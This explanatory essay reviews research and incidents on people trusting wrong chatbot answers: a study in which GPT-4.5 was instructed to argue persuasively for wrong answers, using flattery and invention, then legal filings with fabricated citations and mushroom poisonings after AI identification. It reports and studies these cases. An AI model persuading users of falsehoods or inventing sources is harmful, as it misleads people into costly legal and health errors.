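Psychology students answered 30 questions about science, logic, probability and facts, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's answer. The table shows how often students switched to the model's answer in that last conversation.

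| Last question | Told the right answers along the way? | Model had always been right | Half right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One the student was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| One the student was unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| One the student was sure about and had right | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| One the student was sure about and had right | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |

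Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not reduce the model's influence. The gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. Students who talked to the always-wrong model followed its advice, even though in a survey afterward they reported more mistakes by their model than students with the always-right model did.

Two-thirds of the students who had seen the model give four correct answers gave up a correct answer of their own that they were sure of. This is probably the greater danger for users of today's better chatbots, because a good record makes a rare mistake more persuasive.

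The researchers instructed GPT-4.5 to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to make things up. Ordinary hallucinations happen without such instructions, so these percentages don't show how often ordinary chatbots mislead people. The lesson about feedback applies more broadly, because people mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know and may never find out whether the answer was right.

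Two other studies fit this pattern. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), trusting a chatbot helped participants when its answer was right and made them less accurate when it was wrong. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), participants learned afterward whether the chatbot had been correct. Their average willingness to use it again was 3.6 if it had been right and 1.8 if wrong. Indicators of an answer's factuality made no difference to this willingness, although they might still have helped people spot errors before learning the truth.

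### Why wrong answers sound right

Specific detail is usually a sign of knowledge when a person writes it. Someone who states that a beetle's antennae have eleven segments and that the species got its name in 1837 has probably looked both facts up, because inventing them would take effort and risk embarrassment. A language model produces a number and a year just as easily when it is guessing. Correct terminology is also misleading, because a model can learn the vocabulary of entomology from thousands of documents, while the year might appear in only one or none. A model's writing therefore stays fluent on rare subjects, even though its facts are least reliable there.

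Shekar and colleagues' results support this explanation. The AI's high- and low-accuracy answers did not differ significantly in length, tone or readability, so these features couldn't have helped readers tell them apart. Readers also found both kinds easier to understand than the doctors' answers, some of which were hurried and full of typing errors. Readers probably trusted the AI's answers partly because they were clearly written, regardless of their accuracy.

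Jones and colleagues compared conversations that argued for an answer with a one-line hint that only named one. When students were sure of a correct answer, 17% switched to a wrong one after the hint and 42% after a conversation. Details and terminology may not explain the whole difference, since flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion.

Readers who know something about the subject have a better chance of rejecting a wrong answer. In the first conversation, before the model had a track record, students discussed questions they were confident about. When the model disagreed with them, it persuaded them 84% of the time if it was right and 57% of the time if it was wrong. On the questions they were least sure about, wrong arguments worked as well as right ones. These students were often confident but wrong, so a specialist would presumably do better.

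But specialists have to look for errors to find them. The specialists in *DeepFact* misjudged many of the test claims at first, even though they knew some were planted. Readers outside the field can also check an answer by opening the cited source, asking the question again or asking whether the thing described exists. Each of these takes deliberate effort, and a fluent answer gives them little reason to make it.

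### Court filings

Courts keep the best public record of people relying on wrong answers. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, two lawyers filed a document citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court asked for copies of the decisions, they supplied texts that ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, has collected such cases since 2025. His collection, *AI Hallucination Cases*, mainly covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. It had 1,455 cases in May 2026 and 2,334 by late November, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

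Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the cases involve people representing themselves. In a separate British collection, Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), 64% of entries involve people representing themselves and 18% involve lawyers. The collection includes suspected and disputed cases, and Lee warns that the shares don't show which group makes mistakes more often.

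Two decisions from the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit show how different the errors can be. In *Whiting v. City of Athens* (March 2026), the briefs cited a nonexistent decision, "Berg v. Knox County". The only document on Westlaw that mentioned it was one of the lawyer's own briefs, according to LawNext's *Sixth Circuit slaps steep sanctions on two lawyers for fake citations* (2026).

All the authorities cited in the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), decided that April, were real. John Farris had pleaded guilty and was appealing a longer sentence that he received for leading others in drug trafficking. His court-appointed lawyer had a staff member upload documents to Westlaw's CoCounsel to create a first draft, then worked on the draft for six hours. The judges became suspicious because the file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". They found three quotations that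 didn't appear in the cited sources, and two misdescribed decisions:

| Decision | What the brief claimed | What the court had decided |
|---|---|---|
| *United States v. Washington* | The court reversed a similar increase | The court upheld it |
| *United States v. Anthony* | The court removed an increase because nothing showed that the defendant had directed anyone | The court removed it over how to count the people involved, and the defendant admitted directing others |

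Anyone who checked only that the cases existed would have found nothing wrong. The lawyer had practised for 40 years without being disciplined, so he surely had the training to catch these errors, but he admitted that he hadn't adequately checked the draft. The court removed him from the case, refused to pay him for the appeal and referred him for possible discipline. Farris had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs.

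### Mushrooms

Reports of foraging accidents are less detailed and often leave it unclear how much the chatbot contributed. The OECD's *AI Misidentification of Mushroom Leads to User Poisoning in China*, a machine-written summary, describes a user who photographed a wild mushroom in June 2026 and asked the chatbot Doubao to identify it. Doubao named the wrong species but also gave explicit warnings. The user ate the mushroom anyway and suffered acute kidney failure. If that account is right, the user trusted the identification more than the warnings, which limits how much reassurance we can take from the warnings in most of the answers in Quesma's photograph test.

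A parent in Wuhan with years of experience picking mushrooms used an AI tool as an extra check, according to *一家三口AI识菇中毒，4岁女童进PICU，专家：不采、不买、不吃野生蘑菇* (2026), from the Chinese news service People's Daily Health (人民日报健康客户端). The tool apparently didn't flag the mushrooms as poisonous, and all three members of the family fell ill. One child's liver enzymes rose to more than 100 times the normal level before treatment brought them down. The parent seems to have taken the lack of a warning as evidence that the mushrooms were safe.

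In September 2026, South Korea's Rural Development Administration and Korea Forest Service warned people not to rely on chatbots or photo apps to decide whether a wild mushroom is edible, according to the OECD's *South Korean Authorities Warn Against Using AI for Wild Mushroom Identification*. Seoul Shinmun's *‘GPT’도 구분 못하는 야생독버섯…산에서 만나는 버섯, ‘채취 불가’* (2026) reports that only 418 of the country's 2,389 native mushroom species are known to be edible. The agencies issued the warning as a precaution and didn't cite any poisoning caused by AI.

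In August 2023, the news site 404 Media reported that Amazon was selling foraging guides that a chatbot had apparently written, and the New York Mycological Society urged people to buy only from known authors.

Yang (2026) reports in *Why AI might be behind a surge in cases of mushroom poisoning* that French specialists suspect AI identification contributed to a jump in poisonings in autumn 2026. The health agency ANSES counted 700 mushroom poisonings between September and late October (Landais, 2026, *700 intoxications aux champignons depuis septembre*). But that figure includes every cause, and a good mushroom season could produce a jump by itself.

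AI answers can also frighten people who are in no danger. Thousands of people worried by a quick AI search have overloaded French poison centres since the summer, according to Boursorama's *Manger du moisi, c'est grave ?* ("Is eating mould serious?", 2026). False alarms seldom count as AI incidents, though they can delay help for someone who has been poisoned.

### Why incident counts can't measure accuracy

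These records include only errors that somebody caught and reported. A court can discover a false quotation by opening the cited decision, but if nobody opens it, the case never enters Charlotin's database. The records also don't count the people who used a chatbot without trouble, so they can't be used to calculate an error rate.

The number of briefs caught citing invented cases can rise even while chatbots become more accurate. Suppose lawyers file 10,000 AI-drafted briefs in one year, 4% contain an invented case, and courts catch a quarter of those. The database gains 100 entries. If lawyers file 100,000 the next year, 1% contain an invented case, and courts catch half of those, it gains 500.

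Charlotin's quarterly numbers have fallen during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter when Robert reported them in late November. He largely credits better models. That is plausible, particularly because lawyers seem to be using AI more. In a survey that Hicks cites, 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. But lawyers may also be checking citations more carefully, and judges may be less inclined to write about a familiar problem. Errors like those in *Farris* could also be replacing invented cases, which are easier to catch. The recent figures may still grow as Charlotin finds more decisions.

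Medicine has no comparable public database, although far more people are at risk. In the United States, 43 million patients ask chatbots medical questions at least once a month, according to *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025). If bad answers seriously harmed one in 100,000 of them, that would be 430 people a month. Few of those cases would reach the news, and many patients would never learn the chatbot had been wrong.
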